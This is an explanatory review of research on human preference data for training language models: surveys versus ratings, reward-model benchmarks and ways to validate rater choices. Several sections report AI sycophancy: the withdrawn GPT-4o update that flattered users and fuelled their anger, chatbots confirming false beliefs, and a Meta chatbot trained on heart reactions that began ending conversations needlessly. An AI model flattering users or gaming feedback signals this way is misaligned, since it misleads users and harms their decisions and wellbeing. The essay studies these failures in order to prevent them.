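The 75.8% figure is probably too high. Chung and colleagues trained each model in ten stages, tested it after every stage and kept the best result. Each test had at most ten pairs. If they picked the best stage separately for each test, ten independent rounds of random guessing would have produced an average best score of about 74%. Successive stages of training resemble each other, so the real inflation was smaller, but it could still be large.

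A simpler method that didn't select the best stage was right about 62% of the time using a reader's own choices. A language model given only the reader's survey answers and demographics was right 61% of the time. The survey may have contributed little to that accuracy, because the same model predicted the majority's choice about two times in three when told nothing about the readers. The study is therefore weak evidence that either a reader's choices or their survey answers and demographics reveal much about their individual taste.

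### The same people, 22 months later

PRISM-X suggests that people's stated preferences are fairly stable, so changes in those preferences are less likely to explain why they don't match people's ratings. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues invited back 530 PRISM participants who had, about 22 months earlier, described in their own words how an AI model should behave. By then, the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. When the researchers showed participants their old statements, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences.

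That figure may overstate stability, because people may be reluctant to reject their own statements, and it's easy to keep agreeing that a model should be factual. When given the chance, 47% edited their statement, though mostly in small ways.

The participants then compared four models without knowing which was which. Kirk and colleagues had trained one on everyone's PRISM ratings, and another on the same ratings with an adjustment for each person. The third was an ordinary model with a prompt describing the participant. The prompt gave only demographics for some people, and for others it also summarised their stated preferences and past ratings. The fourth was an ordinary model with no information about the participant.

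| Model | Chosen as best first response |
|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, adjusted for each person | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% |
| Ordinary model with a description of the person | 17.7% |

Training on ratings clearly helped, but tailoring the model to each person added little. After full conversations, participants rated the personalised model only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than a shared model trained on everyone's ratings. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences, but also that the shared model may have learned what people want on particular topics. If participants returned to the same topics, the shared model would already have been partly personalised.

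Describing the person to the model seems to have reduced its chance of being chosen, largely because the description led to shorter responses. They averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the ordinary model and 355 for the two trained on ratings. After adjustment for length, the reduction was no longer clear. A model could therefore do exactly what people had asked for and still lose because its responses were shorter.

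In their 2023 statements, participants mainly asked for models that were factual, professional, human-like and harmless. Two years later, they rated more specific responses higher, which fits those requests fairly well. But they also rated more sycophantic responses higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Training on ratings had also made the models more sycophantic.

### Why don't statements and ratings match better?

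People may not know what drives their choices. The choice blindness experiment, in which raters defended responses they had rejected, makes this plausible, but other evidence suggests that people know a lot about their choices when the attributes are clearly visible. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) gave Americans 100 forced pairwise choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option had nine listed attributes, such as a home's size or kitchen quality. Afterwards, participants said how much weight they had given each attribute.

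For the average participant, the correlation between these answers and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices, and earned more for accuracy, were worse at guessing the weights than the participant was. So participants weren't just inferring their weights from their past choices.

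The task made self-knowledge easier than it is for raters of AI responses. Morris and colleagues told participants to notice how they were choosing, and about half of those choosing homes used only one attribute. A written response doesn't come with a list of its attributes, so a rater may never consider whether they value length.

The reasons PRISM participants gave for their choices support this. Participants who said they chose a response because it was factual usually also rated it as factual, but such reasons had very little connection with the features the researchers measured. People may accurately report how a response seemed to them without knowing that its length made it seem that way. But participants gave their reasons and factuality ratings at the same time, after the conversation, so they may have adjusted one to fit the other.

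Chen and colleagues found that the weight people gave to length also depended on context. They gave it more weight in conversations about controversial topics and after writing a longer message themselves. This weight varied about as much between one person's conversations as it did between people. A single answer to "How important is it that responses are helpful?" therefore can't show that someone wants three paragraphs on immigration policy but one line on how to boil an egg.

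Of the three explanations, poor measurement has the most direct support, because changing the measure changed the result. It can't explain everything, because stated priorities had only a modest effect even with the best measure. Poor self-knowledge probably plays a part for features that people don't think to mention, such as length. Context also limits how well any general statement could predict a particular rating.

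### Which is the value, the statement or the choice?

When people say they want factual responses but reward long ones, what they say is better evidence of what they value. Most people want length for the sake of something else, such as information. Someone who learned that the response they rated highest was long but wrong would probably change the rating rather than decide that factuality had never mattered to them. A rating in PRISM also decided little more than which model the participant talked to next, which weakens the usual reason for trusting choices, that people have to live with them.

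When people read for the experience itself, their choices are better evidence of their preferences than their stated values. If someone says they love literary fiction but picks the thriller 80 times out of 100, the choices are probably a better guide to what they enjoy. Choices also show how people trade one quality against another. A developer can't tell from scores of 90 for helpfulness and 87 for fluency how much clumsy writing people would accept for a more useful answer.

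The criteria people state can also leave out some of what they value. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied 317 million real judgements, such as votes on jokes and decisions to accept academic papers. They compared models that used only written criteria and simple programs with models trained directly on the texts and judgements. The written criteria and programs captured at least 85% of the shared preference that the directly trained models could predict in programming, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Algorithms had found these criteria by studying which texts succeeded, so the criteria people state themselves might capture less.

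When people's stated values conflict with their ratings, collecting more of both can't settle which to believe, because people with different values can produce the same data. Suppose two people say that factuality matters most to them, and both rate longer responses higher. One takes length as a sign of careful research and would be annoyed to learn that the extra text was padding, so the ratings misrepresent what this person values. The other enjoys having plenty to read and chose factuality because it seemed the sensible answer, so here the survey is misleading.

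A researcher could show both people the pattern in their ratings and ask whether they would rather change the ratings or the statement. The first would probably change the ratings, and the second would probably change the statement. But a researcher who treats those answers as final assumes that what people endorse on reflection counts for more than what they do, which is a value judgement that can't be derived from the data.

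## Do the responses people prefer leave them better off?

People can stand by a choice on reflection and still be worse off for it. A patient who carefully compares two answers about a rash may pick the one that recommends the wrong cream and keep defending it. Several studies have recorded both what people liked and how they fared afterwards, such as how quickly they finished a program.

A preferred response can turn out to be the worse one for at least three reasons:

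| Cause of the gap | Example | What might change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| The person can't check the answer | A confident answer gives the wrong deadline for a tax return | Learning the correct deadline |
| The harm comes later | A ready-made essay gets a good mark, but the student can't write one in the exam | Choosing again after the exam |
| The person knowingly wants something else | After a quarrel, someone wants comfort more than good advice | Possibly nothing |

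Hiring experts as raters would help with the tax answer but not with the essay, because the essay is good. The causes can also combine, since someone who wants comfort may not know what harm it will do them.

### Do programmers prefer the assistants that save them time?

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to solve as many programming tasks as they could. One group worked without AI. Each of the other groups used one language model, through either autocomplete, which suggests the next piece of code, or a chat window. The models are long out of date, but the study is still useful because it measured both how much people liked an assistant and how much time it saved them.

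The researchers measured liking by counting the autocomplete suggestions people accepted and the chat messages they copied code from, and by asking them to rate the assistant's helpfulness out of ten.

| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat messages copied | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
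| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

Programmers worked faster with the larger CodeLlama model than with the smaller one, but liked it less. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences don't correlate with performance, which is a strong claim to base on so few models. GPT-3.5 ranked first on every measure, so the rankings differ only in the order of the two CodeLlama models, and the differences in how often programmers accepted or copied their output could be due to chance. The evidence for a difference in speed is stronger. Among people using chat, those with the larger model were 22.8% faster, with an uncertainty interval from 2.8% to 38.7%. The safest reading is that the larger model did help programmers, and their preferences didn't reflect it.

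Participants' comments suggest why. Over half of those using CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete complained that it ignored the context of their work, and its chat version took about ten seconds to respond instead of five. Programmers notice waits and irrelevant suggestions, but they can't know how long the task would have taken with another model. Irritation also matters in itself, so someone who prefers a slightly slower but less annoying tool isn't necessarily making a mistake.

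The share of accepted suggestions that programmers kept matched the time savings better. Accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 stayed in people's code for the next minute more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to look at it properly, so keeping it is better evidence that it was useful.

### Liking and success can agree

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that liking and success went together. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after a few minutes talking to a chatbot, which was either ordinary or instructed to be more sycophantic. Many of the tasks with a right answer paid a bonus for finding it, so people had a reason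 to want the truth.

On tasks with a right answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average participant from the 50th to the 55th percentile. The more sycophantic chatbot mentioned the right answer less often, and participants rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance. When participants could choose which tasks to discuss with an AI, they more often picked those with a right answer, where it could help most.

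The differences in liking are tiny, and the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. About 62% of the arguments it raised supported the way the person was leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. So the experiment shows that people didn't want extra flattery, but it doesn't show that they would have preferred a neutral adviser.

Most of the 30 tasks had no right answer, so it is harder to judge whether the chatbot helped people with those. Across all tasks, the ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann had surveyed, 82% expected it to push people further apart. But moving closer together doesn't necessarily mean that people decided better. If one person gives a stranger more than another does because the first is more generous, an adviser who gets both to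 give the same amount hasn't clearly helped either of them.

### Flattery after a quarrel

People have more reason to welcome flattery when the question is whether they behaved badly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from an online forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read advice that sided with either the poster or the forum. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own past with a chatbot that either endorsed or condemned what they had done.

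Participants used scales from 1 to 7 to rate the quality of the advice, how far they had been in the right, and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower each rating was with flattering advice than with disapproving advice.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of advice | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
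| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, AI or human adviser | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People therefore preferred the advice that made them less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a human had written the advice changed its effect on participants' judgement or willingness to make amends.

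But the comparison was with a harshly critical chatbot. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot in the live chats had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People might mark down a chatbot that condemns them even if they have no preference for flattery. The researchers did not include a neutral condition because people often took neutral responses as approval.

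It is also unclear whether people who are more willing to apologise are better off. In the imagined disputes, an apology was probably right because the forum's readers had agreed on who was at fault. The live chats covered conflicts the researchers had chosen because they were ambiguous, and nobody established which participants owed an apology. Someone who stops blaming themselves for walking away from a bully will score lower on willingness to repair and may be much better off. The researchers also measured what people intended to do a few minutes after the advice, not what they later did.

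Participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. Many apparently didn't realise they were being flattered, so their high ratings don't show that they would knowingly choose flattery over an honest opinion.

### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral chatbot, with a second step that removed any approving language from its responses. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either this chatbot or a sycophantic one. After a single conversation, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had used the neutral one.

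This study suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the disapproving chatbot making people more apologetic, though it isn't a direct replication because it didn't measure willingness to repair. Alternatively, people may again have taken neutrality as approval, so that both groups felt they had an ally.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it and found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their social life outside the study (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups spent as much time with other people and did not differ in emotional well-being.

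The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure. The researchers also chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm. The clearer finding is that people liked the sycophantic chatbot more but gained nothing measurable from it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar study by Luettgau and colleagues, in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their well-being didn't improve.

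In a separate experiment, 500 people talked briefly with each of three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, without knowing which was which. They then chose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

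These people seem to have known that they wanted something other than the best advice. But after three exchanges with each chatbot, they could hardly have known how three weeks of such conversations might affect them. If the drop in social satisfaction is real, they deliberately sought to feel understood but couldn't see that it would leave them less satisfied socially.

The results also fit those of Conlon and Schwardmann if people like flattery only up to a point. Training on people's choices would then push a model towards moderate flattery rather than ever more of it. But the amount people like may differ between questions about a tax bill and questions about a broken friendship, and no single experiment has tested the full range of flattery on both.

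### What people approve of and later regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar patterns in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The researchers used an AI classifier to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory about being under surveillance, declare a partner "toxic", or write every message that a user sends to someone they are dating. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations.

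The researchers also looked at over 500,000 other interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions, and to conversations in which they had visibly come to believe something false. But approval was well below average when there were signs that a user had already acted against their own values because of the AI. For example, some users had sent a message that Claude wrote and then said things like "it wasn't me".

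The low approval is partly a result of how the researchers found these cases. The classifier often identified harmful actions by the user's expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret naturally give fewer thumbs-up. This makes the low approval weaker evidence that people approve at first and disapprove once they see the consequences. The researchers also couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so they missed users who regretted something a week later, as well as those who were glad they had sent the message.

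Users' high approval of conversations that left them with false beliefs is more informative. Those users could not tell that anything was wrong, and more thumbs ratings from them would only have reinforced the mistake. But nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful response, and people who confide in a chatbot may simply rate it more generously.

### Training on thumbs and hearts

People usually give a thumbs-up at the same point as they make a forced pairwise choice, soon after reading and before they have used the response. Two companies have described what happened when they trained models on such reactions.

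In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

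A small example shows how an extra reward can do this. Suppose the main reward scores a candid response 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 2 points higher. The total is:

total reward = main reward + w × thumbs reward

The candid response leads by 0.4 when the weight w is 0.3, but the flattering one leads by 0.2 when w is 0.6. If the starting model is equally likely to write either, and the penalty weight β is 0.1, full optimisation makes the candid response 55 times as likely as the flattering one in the first case, and the flattering response about 7 times as likely as the candid one in the second. A modest change in w can reverse the model's behaviour even though users' reactions haven't changed.

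OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before the release, looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the model. Those users seemed to like it. The company's standard tests also looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and several were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users and later said launching the update was "the wrong call".

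It's hard to tell how much the thumbs data contributed to the episode, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI doesn't report what would have happened without the thumbs reward. OpenAI also gives no figures on harm to users. The episode does show that a model can do well in comparisons run with real users and still behave in ways its developer considers unacceptable. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger.

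*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a more controlled test at Meta. Researchers used a reward model to predict whether a user would give a message a Love reaction, which is a heart. They trained one version of a chatbot with moderate weight on this prediction and another with heavy weight, then randomly assigned users to one of these or to a baseline version. Each version received at least a million prompts.

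The more weight the prediction had in training, the more Love reactions the chatbot received, so the reward model had learned something true about users' reactions. But when the researchers read the responses, they noticed that the chatbot had begun to end conversations unnecessarily, especially in the heavily trained version. Perhaps people are more likely to give a Love reaction to a warm goodbye than to an answer. Anyone who counted only Love reactions would have picked the heavily trained version as the best of the three.

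### Judging advice after seeing the result

If people judge responses too early, a developer could ask for their ratings later, but waiting for real outcomes is slow and users may never report them. In *RLHS* (2025), short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", evaluators instead rate each response after seeing a simulated account of what happened next. Those ratings are then used for training as usual.

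Suppose a shopper asks an AI adviser whether a television has a certain feature. The adviser doesn't know, and half of such televisions have it. The shopper would immediately rate a confident "yes" 9 out of 10, and "the listing doesn't say, so check first" 6. After the purchase, the shopper would rate the confident answer 9 if the television has the feature and 1 if it doesn't, for an average of 5. The cautious answer would have led to a suitable television, so the shopper would now rate it 8. The shopper would therefore favour the confident answer by 3 points at first, but the cautious one by an average of 3 points in hindsight.

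The researchers tested the method on three tasks in which an AI acts as a consultant, and also ran experiments with people. They report that the method produced significantly more useful advice than standard training on immediate feedback, and that users remained highly satisfied. They also found some evidence that the benefit carried over to tasks the AI wasn't trained on.

The method depends on the simulated outcomes being realistic. If the simulation wrongly assumes that 90% of televisions have the feature, the confident answer averages 8.2 and beats the cautious one again. A simulation that contains the same errors as the advice will make the advice look correct. A product's specifications can show whether a television has the feature, but nobody has a reliable simulator for what happens when someone sends an angry letter to their sister. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation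 may not be enough when consequences develop over many stages.

Seeing a single outcome can also mislead evaluators. Advice to take a treatment that works for nine patients in ten will look bad to someone who sees only a patient it didn't help, so evaluators need to see several possible outcomes in realistic proportions.

Hindsight can help when people couldn't check an answer or when the harm came later. It does less for people who knew the cost and accepted it. A developer could estimate how common each case is by giving different information to randomly assigned groups. Suppose everyone compares a flattering review of a job application letter with a critical one:

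| What the group sees | Share choosing the flattering review |
|---|---|
| The two reviews | 70% |
| The reviews and a recruiter's list of the letter's faults | 50% |
| The reviews, the list, and how similar letters fared with employers | 30% |

On these invented figures, being unable to check the reviews explains 20 points of the flattering review's support, and not foreseeing the consequences explains another 20. The remaining 30% may have wanted encouragement all along, though some may not have believed the recruiter.

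### Is it paternalistic to overrule people's choices?

A developer who trains a model to give people what is good for them, rather than what they choose, can be accused of paternalism, which means interfering with adults' decisions for their own benefit. Sharma and colleagues worry about what users approve of, but they accept part of this criticism. In their view, people have to discover their values for themselves, and an AI that substitutes its own judgement for theirs risks disempowering them, even when it is meant to help. They also say that deferring to someone else isn't harmful in itself.

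The objection is weak when people can't check an answer. Someone who prefers the response with the wrong tax deadline still wants to file on time, so a model that gives the right date helps them more than one that gives the date they chose.

When a response causes harm only later, the user's later judgement of it isn't automatically better than the one they made at the time. A student with a night shift and a sick child may know that a ready-made essay will teach them nothing, and may reasonably decide that handing something in matters more. The student may regret this in the exam, but by then they no longer have the shift or the deadline to worry about. A model could ask whether the student wants to learn how to write the essay or just needs it finished.

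The case against interfering is strongest when people know what they are giving up. Someone who wants sympathy after an awful day isn't making a mistake that a developer needs to correct. The evidence of harm is also weak, since Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference of 0.19 points in social satisfaction and none in emotional well-being. Sharma and colleagues would, however, put immediate safety first for people in an acute crisis.

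Letting users pick a style would be one way to respect such differences. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawn update, says that a single default can't suit everyone. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering a choice is enough, because most people picked the sycophantic chatbot even after trying the others. That is a problem only if those people chose badly, which a critic of paternalism would dispute. Telling users how each style tends to affect them would be less intrusive than removing the one they like, but Ibrahim and colleagues leave the question of whether such warnings change anyone's choice to future research.

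Some interference protects other people, so it isn't paternalistic. If flattery persuades a man that he owes his friend no apology, the friend may be worse off too, and the man's wish to feel good doesn't determine what the friend deserves.

The objection is also about people's choices over their own lives, which most raters aren't making. A rater who picks a flattering response to a stranger's question has no special right to decide what that stranger should hear. A developer can discount the rater's taste for flattery without overruling anyone's decision about their own life, but still has to find out what the stranger wanted.

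## How can a preference dataset be validated?

Developers usually test a reward model by training it on some of the comparisons and counting how often it picks the response that the rater chose in the rest. High accuracy on these held-out comparisons shows that the model can predict raters, but not that the raters' choices match what users want, because the held-out labels come from the same people doing the same task and contain the same kinds of errors.

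### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Suppose raters picked the response that users would have wanted in 70 of 100 held-out pairs. In the other 30, they picked a longer response that users would have found less useful. A reward model that has learned the raters' taste for length matches their choice in all 100 pairs, while one that predicts users' preferences perfectly matches only 70. A developer who goes by held-out accuracy would choose the first model, even though it predicts users' preferences less well.

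Random errors are less misleading. If 20% of the labels are reversed, a reward model that always predicts raters' preferences correctly scores 80%, and one that does so 90% of the time scores 74%. The better model still scores higher, but by 6 points instead of 10.

Some researchers test only on labels that raters tend to repeat. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, tested its models only on "much better" judgements. This removes some noise, but it also removes the close pairs and keeps any bias that raters show consistently.

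### Do benchmarks predict the quality of the trained model?

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with responses whose correct ranking its creators believe they know. Its labels don't come from the developer's own raters, so it can reveal errors that held-out accuracy misses. But a developer also needs to know whether using a high-scoring reward model in training will produce a better language model.

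*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts covering subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Other prompts have several correct answers. For example, if a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a good reward model shouldn't strongly prefer "red" to "green".

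Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from a language model. Benchmark scores predicted the quality of the picks, with a correlation of 0.87. They then used 17 of the reward models to train language models. The benchmark identified the weakest reward models, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some with high scores did badly because the model they were built from had a different training history from the language model being trained. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

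#### Accurate scores can be too close together

To pick the best of 16 responses, a reward model only has to rank them correctly. When its scores are used to train a language model, the distance between them matters too. Suppose the language model writes two responses equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another, on the same overall scale, scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both rank the responses correctly, but the variance of the scores is 0.25 for the first reward model and 0.000025 for the second, so the second provides very little training signal.

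*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that low variance slows training no matter how accurate the reward model is. The minimum training time in its theorem grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so in this example it would be about 22 times as long.

They also trained a small language model with six different reward models, including one that ranked every response correctly but gave the responses similar scores. Training with that one worked less well than training with several less accurate reward models. Across the six, the early gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores and −0.28 with its accuracy on the language model's own responses. A measure that combined variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the researchers deliberately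 making one reward model accurate but hard to learn from. Accuracy matters more in longer training, when an inaccurate reward model can start to make the language model worse.

Some errors in a reward model can even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that often writes a mediocre response and rarely an excellent one. If the mediocre response scores 0.8 and the excellent one scores 1, training first makes the mediocre response more common and may then stall. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a very low score, the language model can reach the excellent one sooner.

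Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. They compared the usual measure of accuracy with versions that ignore some harmless errors. These versions usually predicted the results better, but no correlation reached 0.4, and some were negative.

#### More encouraging results

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher correlations for its benchmark, MRMBench. The benchmark fits a small classifier to a reward model's internal representations of responses and tests whether it can tell, for example, correct responses from incorrect ones. For each of six qualities, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity, the benchmark score had a correlation above 0.8 with how often the trained model won comparisons.

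However, the ten reward models in this test were closely related. Huo and colleagues built them from two language models and five amounts of data, then used them all to train the same language model. More data probably improved both the benchmark scores and the results of training, so the correlation might be lower for unrelated reward models. The classifier could also pick up information about correctness that the reward model doesn't use in its scores.

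Benchmarks for particular uses have had mixed results. Scores on *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, correlated at 0.70 with the quality of the responses that reward models picked, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. But "quality" meant similarity to a reference counsellor's response, which may not be what helps a client. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) did better than two earlier tests of personalised reward models, but its correlation with the results of training was only 0.37.

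#### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Two reward models can also have almost the same accuracy but very different effects on the language models trained with them. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Two of these scored within a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. When the researchers trained the same language model with each, one version kept improving, while the other got much worse even though its reward kept rising.

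The reward model that caused the collapse more often gave bad reasons for correct choices. On comparisons from the dataset of Wang and colleagues, its reasons failed to match a reference explanation in 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other reward model. In one example of this error, someone's presentation has gone badly, and a reward model prefers the comforting response only because it has bullet points. A language model trained on such choices could learn to add bullet points instead of comforting people.

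Two reward models are too few to show that bad reasons caused the collapse. The evaluation also relied on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to write the reference explanations and decide whether the reasons matched them. But the result shows that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to different training outcomes.

The earlier paper *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. A benchmark is useful for rejecting bad reward models, but a developer still has to test the trained model. Most of these studies used another model or a standard test to evaluate the trained model, so even a perfect correlation between benchmark scores and those results wouldn't show that users were happier with the model.

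### Nine steps for checking the choices themselves

Developers need to plan these checks before collecting the data. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that most widely used preference datasets can't be checked for consistency afterwards, because the same person rarely judged the same response twice. The checks that take the least effort come first, since their results affect how to interpret the others.

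1. Decide whose preferences the dataset should represent and what counts as a real preference. It could be what users would choose when they have to live with the result, what they would endorse on reflection, or what leaves them better off. This step catches a dataset with no clear purpose, which nobody could validate. It can't show that the developer chose the right standard.

2. Match the raters and their information to that population. Ask some target users to judge pairs that paid raters have already judged, and tell the raters what a user would know. If raters agree with users less than with each other, they may have different preferences or lack information. But users may also just be less consistent. If both groups had the same preferences but swapping errors of 15% for raters and 25% for users, raters would agree with each other 74.5% of the time and with users 67.5% of the time.

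3. Repeat some comparisons several days later. Low repeat agreement reveals careless answers, missing preferences or preferences that vary, and the swapping-error formula turns it into an estimated error rate. High agreement doesn't show that raters understood the question. If they all think "helpful" means "detailed", they can give the same wrong answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews about how raters interpret such words.

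4. Swap the order of the two responses in half of the repeated comparisons. This catches people who choose by position. If repeat agreement is 80% in the original order and 70% after a swap, raters probably made about 10% of their choices by position alone. The check can't show why they made the other choices.

5. Reword some prompts without changing their meaning, and keep the responses the same. If people change their choices more often than in plain repeats, they are reacting to the wording. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of raters gave inconsistent ratings to equivalent content. Several people should confirm that each new version means the same, because a real difference in meaning would look like a wording effect. Stable choices can still contain a bias that has nothing to do with the wording.

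6. Offer a tie option to a random subset of raters, to find out whether undecided raters use length to break ties. The check can't show whether this is a habit or a weak preference for longer responses.

7. Embed a small factorial experiment that varies, for example, correctness and length independently. It can reveal that raters reward length for its own sake or miss errors in long responses. It says nothing about attributes that nobody thought to vary.

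8. Make some of people's choices about their own jobs consequential. Comparing these with choices that have no effect catches attributes that people overvalue when they don't have to live with the result. Real stakes don't guarantee good choices, since people can be hurried or misinformed when they choose for themselves.

9. Compare the choices with an outcome measured later, such as whether a complaint got a refund. This catches responses that look good at first but don't work. The outcome also depends on luck and on what the user did with the response, and a refund says nothing about whether the user felt comfortable sending the letter.

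Behaviour is an imperfect benchmark in both of the last two steps. A person may accept a poor response because they had no time to ask for another, or ignore a good one because it arrived too late. If raters' choices don't match behaviour, the developer should find out why before assuming the raters were wrong.

### How many judgements does a check need?

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of judgements needed to detect that a majority prefers one option. If the true majority is 50% plus d, the number is approximately:

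n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (4 × d²)

For the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, z₁ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a real majority (80% power), z₂ is 0.84. For a 55% majority, d is 0.05, so n is about 780.

Swapping errors raise this number because they bring the recorded majority closer to an even split. With a swapping error of 0.2, a true majority of 55% becomes:

0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 53%

Now d is 0.03, so the researcher needs about 2,180 judgements. The table shows how many judgements other majorities require, again at 80% power.

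| True majority | No swapping error | Swapping error 0.1 | Swapping error 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 1,230 | 2,180 |
| 60% | 200 | 310 | 550 |
| 70% | 50 | 80 | 140 |

Lee applied the formula to 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 judgements after dropping ties. In six of those pairs, the winning model won at most 60% of the judgements. A typical pair among those six would need about 500 judgements for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller study may therefore find no clear winner even when one model is better.

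Carefully chosen prompts can make differences between models easier to detect. On MT-Bench, a test with a fixed set of prompts, people's preferences between two models varied less from prompt to prompt than on Chatbot Arena. But a developer who chooses prompts this way may learn less about what users ask in everyday life.

#### Limits of the formula

The formula assumes independent judgements and leaves out ties. Lee's main evidence comes from only 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena and 15 on MT-Bench, mostly in ordinary chat. But close comparisons were also common in smaller analyses of images and code.

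Judgements in a validation study may be less independent than those on Chatbot Arena, because each rater usually judges many pairs. If every rater makes 20 judgements, and judgements by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. Detecting a 55% majority then takes about 1,520 judgements instead of 780.

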